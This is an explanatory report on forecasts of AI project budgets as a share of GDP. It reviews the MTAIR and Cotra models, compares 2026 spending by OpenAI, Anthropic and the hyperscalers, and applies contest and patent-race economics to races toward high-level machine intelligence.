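# AI project budgets as a share of GDP: the effect of a race to high-level machine intelligence and the historical comparisons

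## The claim and the forecasting models it comes from

Forecasts of when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive often depend on how much a single AI project could spend. Developers produce modern AI systems by running very large computations on expensive chips, and a project's budget limits their size. Some forecasters express the budget as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. They assume that a race between companies or governments would push the largest project's budget up to a certain share of GDP, where it would then stay.

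They need the budget because the computing power open to a project in a given year equals its budget divided by the cost of computation. Forecasters count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and use the term price-performance for the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware delivers. Let *s* be the project's share of output, *Y* the output of the economy and *q* price-performance. The computation *C* that the project can buy is then

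*C* = *s* × *Y* × *q*

Forecasters have decades of data on *Y* and *q* and can extend both with some confidence. The record for *s* is much shorter. AI spending has risen fast from a very low base, and the data don't directly show where the rise would stop, so forecasters have looked to other large projects to estimate a limit.

### The MTAIR budget module

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) included the claim about races in a model in 2021. Its researchers aimed to map the debate over existential risk from AI as a network of linked hypotheses, using software that calculates the probabilities of various failures from a user's estimates. They wanted to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. The term means machines that can, singly or together, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do, or quickly learn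 to do them. The researchers preferred it to "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI", which many readers take to carry assumptions of their own. A machine would need very broad abilities to meet the definition of HLMI, because managers, scientists and company founders all process information for a living, and do so in messy physical and social settings.

In the MTAIR model, high-level machine intelligence arrives by a given technical route once both the software and the hardware are sufficient. The budget affects only the hardware side, where the model divides it by the cost of computation. Price-performance improves along the existing trend in chip density until that trend ends, and then at a new and uncertain rate. In each year after that, there is some chance that improvement stops altogether, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit may set a final limit.

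The budget starts in 2021 at the level of the most expensive AI project up to that time. It then follows the recent steep trend in AI computation for a number of years chosen by the user, which may be zero. When the trend ends, the budget grows only as fast as world GDP, with two exceptions. If companies race to HLMI, the budget rises until it reaches the same share of world GDP as technology firms' research and development (R&D) budgets. If a government starts a large HLMI project, the budget rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP. The MTAIR researchers took that figure from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. They thought a large government project was particularly likely if major governments were racing.

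Each of these paths ends with spending at a constant share of some economy's GDP. Without a race, the share stays at whatever level it had reached when the trend stopped. With a race between companies, it stays at the R&D level, and with a government project, it stays at 1%. In this model, a race can therefore change the level of spending but not whether the share becomes constant. If the trend ran long enough to carry the budget past the R&D share by itself, the assumption about racing companies would not raise the level.

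The percentages also refer to different economies: the path without a race and the path with racing companies use world GDP, while the government path uses the GDP of the richest country. "Richest" here has to mean the largest total output, since the comparison is with American megaprojects. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so 1% of US GDP is about 0.25% of world GDP. A government project therefore outspends racing companies only if the R&D share is below about 0.25% of world GDP. Whether it is depends partly on whether "tech firms' R&D budgets" means one firm's budget or the sum of several, which is unclear from MTAIR's wording. One firm's budget is the natural match for one project.

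### Cotra's spending rule

MTAIR took most of its estimates of how much computation HLMI would need from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which has its own spending rule. Cotra, at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a project could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), and released the report as a work in progress. In the summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, a transformative model would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies were running. This target differs slightly from HLMI.

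Cotra's rule covers the computing cost of the largest training run, the computation that produces one model. Under the rule, that cost is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles about every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Cotra expected that GDP to grow at 3% a year.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning behind the doubling time. The largest technology companies of 2020 held about $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, and their market values tended to be about ten times as large. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow between 10% and 50% of its market value for a project that might be transformative, so by 2040 it could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on one. Much of the money would go to salaries, data and smaller experiments. Cotra put the full cost of a project at 2 to 10 times the computing cost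 of its final run, and so arrived at about $100 billion for that run.

A rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years means a doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra called this "about two years", and the figure is 2 years in both her template spreadsheet and Epoch AI's summary. Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5 years for the whole period from 2025 to allow for slower growth later on, and Cotra accepted that reading when she reviewed it. If a run cost $1 billion in 2025, one in 2040 would cost $181 billion with a doubling time of 2 years and $64 billion with one of 2.5. Spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s with the shorter doubling time and in the late 2040s with the longer one.

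Cotra based the cap on state megaprojects rather than on company finance, which she had used for the growth path beneath it. She cited total spending of about 1.7% of one year's GDP for the Manhattan Project, over five years, and 3.6% for Apollo, over its four peak years. A commenter on the draft objected to using national GDP, arguing that multinational companies draw on the world economy and that a cap tied to world output might be about four times as high. Cotra replied that she had considered world output but had then wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination would probably be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. She chose national GDP because it offers more reference points.

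That reason is one of convenience, and she acknowledged her uncertainty. The 1% is a substitute for a calculation she sketched in the same exchange, which would not need a share of GDP. A forecaster could estimate the value that a transformative model would create, how much of it the developer could keep, and the size of the leading firm, and then work out what a rational firm would invest. She suspected that real firms would spend less, since they might be unable to raise the capital.

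Once spending reaches the cap, computation grows much more slowly. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, so price-performance grows by 32% a year. While spending also doubles every two years, the computation in the largest run doubles every 1.1 years. At the cap, spending grows only with GDP, at 3% a year, and the doubling time of computation rises to 2.3 years. From then on, at these rates, spending ten times the share of GDP brings any given amount of computation forward by about seven and a half years but doesn't change the growth rate.

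Running the model with other people's inputs showed how much the spending rule matters to the final forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. Just over 30 of the superforecasters answered the question on spending. Their median answers put the cost of the largest training run at $35 million by the end of 2024 and implied that spending would double every 8.4 years. At that rate, it would still be under $20 billion in 2100, far below the cap. Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model and left the other inputs unchanged. The median date for TAI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the growth of spending accounted for more of the shift than any other input.

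The superforecasters' starting point soon proved too low. Hadshar notes that by 2023 Epoch AI's cost estimate for the most expensive training run to date had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024, though it was still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. The exercise is better evidence of how sensitive the model is to its inputs than of when TAI will come.

### One percentage, several quantities

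Cotra and the MTAIR researchers both use a figure of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, but for different things. Cotra's figure is the most that spending on computation for one training run could ever reach, while MTAIR's is the level that spending on a whole project reaches and then stays at. If a full project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, a project whose run hit Cotra's cap would cost between 2% and 10% of a year's GDP in total. That is more than the Manhattan Project's total, and Apollo's total falls inside the range.

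Epoch AI's later *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* follows Cotra in treating $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021, as an important threshold for the cost of the largest training run. After a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* defined such a programme partly as one in which total investment in computing reaches a share of US GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peak. The peak is the highest share reached in any one year, and the definition does not imply that spending would stay at that level.

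Cotra's rule also differs from MTAIR's because it doesn't include a race. In her forecast, companies spend more because a transformative model would be worth an enormous amount to whoever built it, with or without rivals. If that value alone is enough to raise spending to the cap, a race can only make spending reach it sooner. The race has a larger effect in MTAIR, because without one the budget stops growing faster than GDP as soon as the earlier trend ends.

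The MTAIR researchers acknowledged that their budget module leaves out budget cuts. They thought cuts were plausible, especially if AI went through another "winter" of lost interest and funding, but they expected budgets to recover before HLMI, leaving the final figure unchanged. This simplification is reasonable for estimating the level of spending but weaker for estimating the date of HLMI, because a decade of low funding would delay everything that depends on the budget.

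The module also has no feedback loops, because its network runs in one direction. AI systems that fall short of HLMI might still raise GDP, so even a constant share of GDP could buy more each year than the model allows. Cotra's fixed 3% growth rate also omits this effect, and some XPT forecasters suggested that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling arbitrarily high.

The other missing feedback loop is between hardware spending and hardware prices. Orders from a project that takes a noticeable share of GDP could push chip prices up while factories are short of capacity, or bring them down later as manufacturers gain scale and experience. Either way, the cost of computation would depend on the budget, so dividing the budget by a fixed cost would not reliably show how much computation the project could buy.

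### The argument in four premises

The reasoning about budgets in the two models can be combined into an argument with four premises, although it isn't written as an argument in either. Any one of the premises could be false while the others are true.

1. A race raises spending relative to output. Projects with rivals take a larger share of GDP than the same projects would without them. The premise fails if something other than motive holds budgets down, such as the supply of capital or chips, or if the prize alone already draws out all the money there is.

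2. Spending settles at a share of output. After its rise, the budget neither falls back nor keeps gaining on GDP. MTAIR needs this premise in full. Cotra needs only a ceiling, together with the expectation that spending will eventually grow in step with GDP.

3. History shows the size of that share. For companies the evidence is the R&D budgets of large technology firms, and for governments it is Manhattan and Apollo. The premise requires that the older figures measure the same thing as an AI project's budget, over a comparable period and against the same GDP.

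4. The share decides whether an HLMI project is feasible. At a given price of computation, a project with the larger share can afford enough of it by a certain date and a project with the smaller share cannot. This holds only if computation is what the project lacks, and only if the amount required falls between what the two budgets would buy.

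## What counts as a project's budget, and how large it is in 2026

AI spending in 2026 ranges from less than 0.1% to 3.5% of US GDP, depending on whose spending one counts. Writers often compare four quantities as if they were the same: the cost of a single training run, what one laboratory spends in a year, what one company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips (its capital expenditure, or capex), and a whole country's investment in AI. The premises about races and fixed shares concern a single project, so the closest match for a project's budget is a laboratory's yearly spending minus the cost of serving customers.

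### Four kinds of spending

The cost of a training run covers the chips and electricity used to produce one model. It leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, staff and data. It also leaves out inference, the computation that answers users' requests once the model is finished. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 brought in about $6 billion in revenue, with a 30% margin after inference costs, which implies that inference cost roughly $4 billion.

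A report of a "$10 billion training cluster" and an estimate of a $420 million training run can describe the same run, because the first counts the full price of the servers and the second counts only the share of their life that the run uses. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of servers and uses all of them for a three-month run. Google expects its servers to last six years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a quarterly tally of spending by the largest technology companies. On that basis, the run uses a twenty-fourth of the servers' life, which is worth about $420 million.

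A laboratory's yearly spending includes all its runs and experiments, staff, marketing and the computing that serves customers. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports OpenAI's total for 2025 from audited documents that the *Financial Times* also verified. In May 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion that year on computing alone, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026).

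The $50 billion figure may turn out to be too low. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion, up from roughly $17 billion the quarter before. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) also describes a surge in spending in the second half of the year.

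Serving users accounts for a minority of OpenAI's spending on computing. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts inference costs at $8.4 billion for 2025 and a projected $14.1 billion for 2026. The 2026 amount is 28% of Brockman's figure of $50 billion, which leaves about $36 billion for training, experiments and other internal work.

Anthropic has disclosed more because it is preparing to go public. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion on compute, out of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), which cites the updated filing. More than half of that compute spending, $9.9 billion, came in the third quarter. Part of the increase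 was due to higher prices. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the quarter's capacity came from short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones.

The filing also shows roughly how Anthropic's compute spending divides between customers and research. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which $2.38 billion, or 27%, went on serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

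Such a split describes how a laboratory used its chips, and the laboratory can change it. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the costs. It also had more demand from customers than it could meet, so it could, in effect, have rented out its research chips at a profit. A laboratory that believed it was close to a decisive result could instead train with capacity it had bought for customers. The research part is thus the better estimate of the project's present budget, and the whole compute bill is closer to what the project could use at short notice.

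Company capex is larger still and less closely tied to any one project. For 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to Fitzgerald's October count. These sums pay for all the companies' long-lived assets. Amazon's cloud-computing division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter. Much of the capacity in the data centres is also for sale. Klein (2026) points out in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that Amazon and Oracle mainly sell computing to others, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also supply their own AI laboratories.

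Capex and laboratory spending also overlap. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Anthropic's spending includes the rent and Amazon's capex already includes the chips, so adding the two counts the same hardware twice. The timing differs too, because capex includes the full price of a server when the company buys it, while rent spreads that price over years of use.

Klein finds that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre construction equalled 2.5% of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% for 2009–2024. This measure of national investment covers every business in the country, so it includes a law firm's laptops as well as the chips that train frontier models.

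Including software makes the total larger. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble*, published in early 2026, put American investment in data centres, computers and software at over $1 trillion a year, or about 3.5% of GDP. Software made up more than $750 billion of that. But Klein finds that business investment in software has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace, so most of the $750 billion would probably have been spent without the AI boom. Apricitas also says the boom vastly exceeds the Manhattan and Apollo projects, but this compares a whole industry's investment, including much ordinary business software, with two individual projects.

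### Choices that change the share

A project's share of GDP depends on whose GDP is used, as well as whose spending is counted. In 2026, US GDP is roughly $32 trillion and world GDP roughly $125 trillion, so 1% is about $320 billion of US GDP or $1.25 trillion of world GDP. National GDP suits a government programme, because the programme depends on one country's taxes. World GDP suits a multinational company better, though most published comparisons use US GDP.

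Spending and the GDP it is compared with should at least cover the same territory. Klein calculates that six listed "hyperscalers", the operators of the largest data centres, were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That equals about 3.1% of US GDP, which is more than the 2.5% he gives for all American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings. Both figures can be right because the hyperscalers also build abroad and buy other assets. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of their capex is spent in the United States.

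Multi-year totals cause larger errors when they are compared with a single year's GDP. Goldman Sachs expects AI capex of about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, and a comparison quoted by R&D World equates this to almost a quarter of annual US GDP. Spread evenly over the six years, this is about $1.3 trillion a year, or 4% of US GDP in 2026.

Anthropic's contract commitments are far larger than its annual spending on compute. Its purchase and lease commitments totaled $895.4 billion as of its November filing, or 2.8% of one year's US GDP. Only about half of that falls due before the end of 2030, and some of the contracts run to 2036. If the fourth quarter matches the third, its compute bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion, or 0.09% of GDP. The total for commitments also depends on which amounts are counted. From the September version of the filing, Reuters reported obligations of $518 billion,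 while Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782–807 billion by including upper limits and estimates along with guaranteed minimums.

The remaining choice is whether to count gross spending or only spending above an earlier trend. Businesses bought computers before the AI boom and would have kept buying them without it. Epoch AI addresses this in its estimate of American data-centre investment, which has three components.

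Epoch AI expresses the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's official series for computers and related equipment as a share of GDP. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in that share to the present and attributes everything above the trend line to AI. It uses the Census Bureau's full figure for data centre construction, without subtracting a trend.

Networking equipment has to be estimated separately because the official series mixes data-centre switches with other telecoms gear. The switch maker Arista had 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches in late 2025 and earned 91% of its switch revenue in that market. Scaling up Arista's sales implies a world market of about $36 billion a year. Epoch AI assigns 70% of that to the United States and adds an estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which many AI data centres use instead of Ethernet.

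The method counts some ordinary business computing as AI if that computing has grown faster than its old trend, and it underestimates AI spending if companies have cut back on office computers to pay for AI servers. It also leaves out the AI hardware that businesses were already buying between 2015 and 2022, which is part of the baseline. As a check, Epoch AI compared the growth in computer spending since mid-2023 with imports of graphics processors and Nvidia's sales to American customers, and found that the three moved closely together.

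A cruder version of the same subtraction, using Klein's figures, takes the 1.3% average from the current 2.5% and leaves 1.2% of GDP, or about $380 billion a year instead of about $800 billion. Spending above trend is the right evidence for the claim that a race raises spending, because that claim is about a change. But the amount of computation a project can buy depends on its total spending, including what it would have spent anyway.

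### Spending in 2026 as a share of GDP

Laboratories seldom publish the cost of a training run, so the 2026 figure has to be estimated from their wider budgets. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent on research computing at a rate of about $12 billion a year. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, the ratio Cotra uses, that run would cost $1.2 billion to $6 billion. The same ratio applied to the $36 billion that OpenAI has left after paying for inference gives $3.6 billion to $18 billion. The upper ends are probably too high, because a year of research computing at either company goes into several models. The cost is most likely in the low billions of dollars, but this estimate could be wrong by a factor of several.

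| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run (inferred) | $1–18 billion | 0.004–0.06% | 0.001–0.01% | Research only |
| Anthropic's compute, 2026 (fourth quarter assumed equal to third) | $29 billion | 0.09% | 0.02% | Mostly research in the first half |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 (May forecast) | $50 billion | 0.16% | 0.04% | About 28% inference |
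| Amazon's capex, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% | 0.18% | Mostly cloud customers |
| Capex of the four largest buyers, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% | 0.6% | Cloud customers, own products, own laboratories |
| The same, third quarter at an annual rate | $840 billion | 2.6% | 0.7% | As above |
| US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, third quarter at an annual rate | $800 billion | 2.5% | 0.6% | All business uses |
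| The same, above the 2009–2024 average | $380 billion | 1.2% | 0.3% | Mostly AI |

The two rows for the four largest buyers differ because spending rose during the year. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and four times that amount is more than their guidance for the full year.

On these numbers, no AI project's budget is close to 1% of US GDP. OpenAI's spending on research computing, about $36 billion, would have to grow roughly ninefold to reach it, or somewhat less counting salaries. A training run at Cotra's cap would cost $320 billion, about eighteen times the top of the inferred range. Amazon's capex, the largest of any company, is only 0.7% of US GDP, and Amazon builds most of its data centres for other companies to use. The totals of 2% and more are for groups of companies or a country.

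### OpenAI's $856 billion plan

The largest published plan for a single laboratory comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July 2026 for a computing deal. The *Financial Times* reported on the presentation in September. It puts spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion. The plan covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the period as four years at one point, but dividing by four would make the yearly figure a quarter too high.

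The plan averages $171 billion a year over five years, or 0.54% of US GDP in 2026. If US GDP grows 4.5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it would total about $175 trillion over that period. The plan would then amount to 0.49% of US GDP and about 0.12% of world GDP.

OpenAI's spending in 2030 could be well above the plan's annual average. If the company spends $50 billion in 2026, it will have $806 billion left for the following four years. Spread evenly, that would be about $200 billion a year, or some 0.56% of US GDP. If spending instead grew by the same percentage every year, it would have to grow by about 65% a year and would reach about $366 billion in 2030, just under 1% of that year's US GDP. Under the plan, a single company's spending on computing could therefore approach the 1% in Cotra's and MTAIR's models, but only in 2030 and only if it follows the steeper path.

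Much of that computing would serve users, since the total covers capacity both to train models and to run them. The reported figures don't separate the two, but OpenAI's 2026 accounts suggest a range. If inference stayed at 28% of computing, it would cost $240 billion and leave about $615 billion for research. Inference also equals about 39% of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of $36 billion. If it stayed at that share of the $840 billion in revenue the company expects over the five years, it would cost about $330 billion and leave about $525 billion for research. Research would therefore average between 0.30% and 0.35% of US GDP, around two-thirds of what the headline total implies. It would be higher if inference became cheaper, or if OpenAI missed its revenue target but kept to its spending plan, though lower revenue might make that harder.

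The plan has also changed quickly. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a commitment of roughly $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it was targeting about $600 billion by 2030, and the July figure is 43% higher than that. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the February target referred to "compute" and the July one to computing power and infrastructure, so some of the increase may come from a wider definition. Stan adds that partners finance much of the construction. A laboratory can therefore use data centres long before it has paid for them, and its spending in a given year may understate the computing it can use.

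### How earlier forecasts compare

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 and the tournament's median forecast of $35 million for 2024 were both for the cost of a single training run, so the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend each year don't directly show which forecast was right.

Company spending makes a $1 billion training run in 2025 plausible. OpenAI's total costs that year were $34 billion, of which inference took $8.4 billion. A run at a tenth of the remainder would have cost $2.6 billion. A $1 billion run would have been difficult for Anthropic, which spent somewhat more than $1.2 billion on all its training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025. Hadshar records that in 2022 Cotra lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run by 2025. If OpenAI did carry one out, her original forecast was better than the revision. She also expected the most expensive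 run to be for an unreleased model and to cost 2 to 8 times as much as the runs for released ones. If she was right, estimates based on released models would miss it.

Even the most aggressive version of the superforecasters' median was $70 million. According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters had estimated what the largest run cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier. This method is sensible for a quantity that changes slowly, but AI spending was doubling in months. Their forecast of $35 million for one run in 2024 was about what OpenAI had spent on all its computing in 2017.

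The forecasts' growth rates have proved less accurate than their starting points. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion in 2026, doubling about every ten months. Cotra's forecast had the cost of the largest run doubling about every two years, and the superforecasters' had it doubling every 8.4 years. Leaving out inference hardly changes the result. The comparison is imperfect because the largest run may take a shrinking share of a laboratory's budget as the number of models and experiments grows. But that share would have to shrink very fast for the run's cost to grow as slowly as either forecast predicted.

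In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027. His figure covers all companies and countries, which makes it a worldwide version of national investment. The forecast looks close to correct, though perhaps a little late. The six hyperscalers in Klein's count were spending at a rate of $1 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Some of that paid for things other than AI, but the count leaves out many other companies that were building data centres. OpenAI's $50 billion of spending on computing in 2026 is a twentieth of $1 trillion.

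## How a race between companies raises spending

A company might spend $50 billion a year on AI because it fears a rival, because customers want more than it can supply, or because the technology would be worth the money even to a monopolist. The effect of a race is the difference between what the company spends and what it would spend with the same technology and the same potential profit but no competitors.

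A comparison of spending with and without a race has to hold each company's expected profit constant, because rivals reduce that profit. A company with no competitors keeps the whole market, while one of five equal competitors can expect a fifth of it. Comparing their spending directly would mix the effect of the race with the effect of a smaller expected profit.

### The Tullock contest

Economists call a situation a contest when rivals spend money to improve their chances of a prize and the losers don't get their money back. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, traces the field partly to the economist Gordon Tullock, who assumed that each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If one rival spends *x*, all the rivals together spend *X*, and the prize is worth *V*, that rival's expected profit is

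*V* × *x*/*X* − *x*

Another dollar raises the rival's chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². The rival keeps adding dollars until the last one brings in exactly a dollar of expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² = 1. If *n* equal rivals all do this, *X* equals *nx*, and solving for *x* gives

spending by each rival = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

spending by all rivals = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

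Both amounts are proportional to the prize, so if the prize is a fixed fraction of GDP, the spending is too. This gives the idea of a fixed share some basis in theory. The table uses a prize of 2% of GDP, with dollar amounts for the US economy of 2026.

| Equal rivals | Each project's spending | All projects' spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% of GDP ($160 billion) | 1.00% of GDP ($320 billion) |
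| 3 | 0.44% ($142 billion) | 1.33% ($427 billion) |
| 5 | 0.32% ($102 billion) | 1.60% ($512 billion) |
| 10 | 0.18% ($58 billion) | 1.80% ($576 billion) |

When more companies compete for the same prize, their total spending rises but each project's budget falls. The budget per project is the relevant figure because MTAIR's budget and Cotra's cap both concern a single project. For each company to spend 1% of GDP on its project, the prize would have to be worth 4% of GDP if two companies compete and 6.25% if five do.

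The prize and the spending must also cover the same period. If the whole prize were worth 2% of one year's GDP and the race lasted five years, each of two rivals would spend only 0.1% of GDP a year. But a company that won a lasting lead in AI could collect profits for decades, so the prize might be many times larger than 2%. The table shows how spending varies with the number of rivals, but forecasting the level of spending also requires an estimate of the prize.

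The result depends partly on how strongly spending decides the winner. In Corchón's more general version of the model, a rival's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power, and the rivals' total spending is multiplied by that power. With a power of one half, two rivals competing for the 2% prize would spend 0.25% each. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), with a power of 2 or more they would spend the entire prize between them, or about 1% each on average.

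Rivals may also be unequal. Suppose winning would be worth 3% of GDP to one company and 1% to the other, perhaps because the first already has the customers. Corchón's formula then gives spending of 0.56% of GDP for the stronger company and 0.19% for the weaker. The stronger company spends slightly more than it would if winning were worth 2% to each, but total spending falls from 1% to 0.75%, because the weaker company has less to gain and its lower spending puts less pressure on the stronger one.

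The third assumption is that every unit of effort costs the same. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) contrasts this with a contest in which costs rise with the square of effort. In the second contest, the fraction of the prize that contestants spend grows with the prize. If laboratories had to pay more for each additional chip, their spending might not stay a constant share of GDP even if the prize kept pace with GDP.

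*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reviews laboratory experiments in which subjects often spend more than the model predicts. Company boards with auditors and lenders may be more careful than these subjects, but they may also misjudge a prize that no company has ever won.

### A lone company still has to build the technology

Tullock's formula isn't enough for the thought experiment, because it gives a single contestant a budget of zero. The formula assumes that a lone contestant wins by spending any sum, however small. But a lone AI company would still have to create the technology, and might fail.

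A small change to the formula allows for the possibility that nobody wins. Suppose a lone company has an even chance of success if it spends 0.5% of GDP. When a company spends *x*% of GDP and its rivals together spend *R*%, its chance of winning is then *x*/(*x* + *R* + 0.5). Each company again spends until another dollar adds just one dollar to its expected winnings.

If the prize is worth 2% of GDP, a lone company would spend 0.5% of GDP. Two equal rivals would spend 0.43% each, or 0.87% together. Each rival can expect only half the prize, and a lone company with that much to gain would spend 0.21%. A race therefore roughly doubles what a company spends for the same expected gain, but each rival still spends less than a lone company that keeps the whole prize.

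Whether a race increases the largest project's budget depends on what would happen without one. If several companies would otherwise operate in separate markets, the race raises each company's budget. If one company would otherwise dominate, the race raises total spending but may make the largest project smaller. MTAIR's budget module includes an effect of racing but doesn't specify which of these situations the race is compared with.

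### Patent races and sunk costs

Patent-race models add time to the contest. A company's spending raises its chance of making a discovery in any given month, and the first company to make it gets the patent. The results depend heavily on when companies pay.

In Loury's model, from *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each company pays for its research at the start. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains that this race is equivalent to a Tullock contest if the companies are also patient. Each company's budget is again smaller when it has more rivals. *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (2019) models research by competing manufacturers and finds the same pattern, with each company investing less and the industry investing more as the number of companies grows.

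Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation: A reformulation*, changed how companies pay for research and got the opposite result for the individual company. In their model, a company pays a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost until somebody makes the discovery. With more rivals, the discovery comes sooner, so a company that speeds up expects to pay its higher running cost for less time. It also has more to lose from being slow. Each company therefore spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, although the race is shorter.

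Some of an AI laboratory's costs, such as salaries and short-term rentals, can stop soon after a race ends, as in Lee and Wilde's model. Others, such as Anthropic's long-term purchase and lease commitments, are closer to the up-front payment in Loury's model, because much of the money falls due whether Anthropic wins or not. The longer laboratories' contracts are, the less reason there is to expect extra rivals to increase each laboratory's budget.

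John Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs, from *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), gives another reason why a single project's share might not fall. A sunk cost is one that a company can't recover. Sutton called it endogenous when the company chooses how much to spend in order to make its product more attractive, usually through research or advertising. As a market grows in an industry where buyers readily switch to a better product, the leaders spend more on quality and smaller companies can't keep up, so a few large companies remain even though the market is larger.

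Sutton's theory predicts that as a market grows, the leading company's research budget grows with it and the number of rivals stays small. The theory fits frontier AI fairly well, since a laboratory can spread the cost of a better model over all its users. Under the theory, the budget depends on the size of the AI market, so it would be a constant share of GDP only once that market stopped growing faster than the economy.

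### Models made for AI

Most models of AI races are about safety and speed, and few let companies choose a budget. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each competitor a fixed level of capability that reflects its talent, money and other resources. Each competitor then chooses how much safety to provide, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Competitors cut safety to get ahead, which encourages others to do the same. The model explains why a race might be dangerous, but because money is fixed from the start, it can't show whether a race raises spending.

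In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri model a race in which teams choose how much to invest. Every team pays for its research, but only the winner gains. They conclude that only the most competitive teams would enter, so there are unlikely to be many serious contenders. In Tullock's model of contests, fewer contenders means lower total spending across the industry but a larger budget for each project.

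Uncertainty gives companies a reason to postpone spending that they can't reverse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from this standard result and adds a large advantage for the winner. The prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting, so companies invest earlier, even when failure could be a catastrophe for everyone. A race could therefore raise spending steeply by bringing forward money that companies would have spent later anyway. Such a rise would be poor evidence that spending will stay at a higher share of GDP.

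*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the thought experiment by comparing a race with a case in which speed doesn't affect who wins. In the paper, three laboratories each own a stock of computing power that doubles every six months. Each uses 5% of it for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers. A one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. Faster research also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three laboratories.

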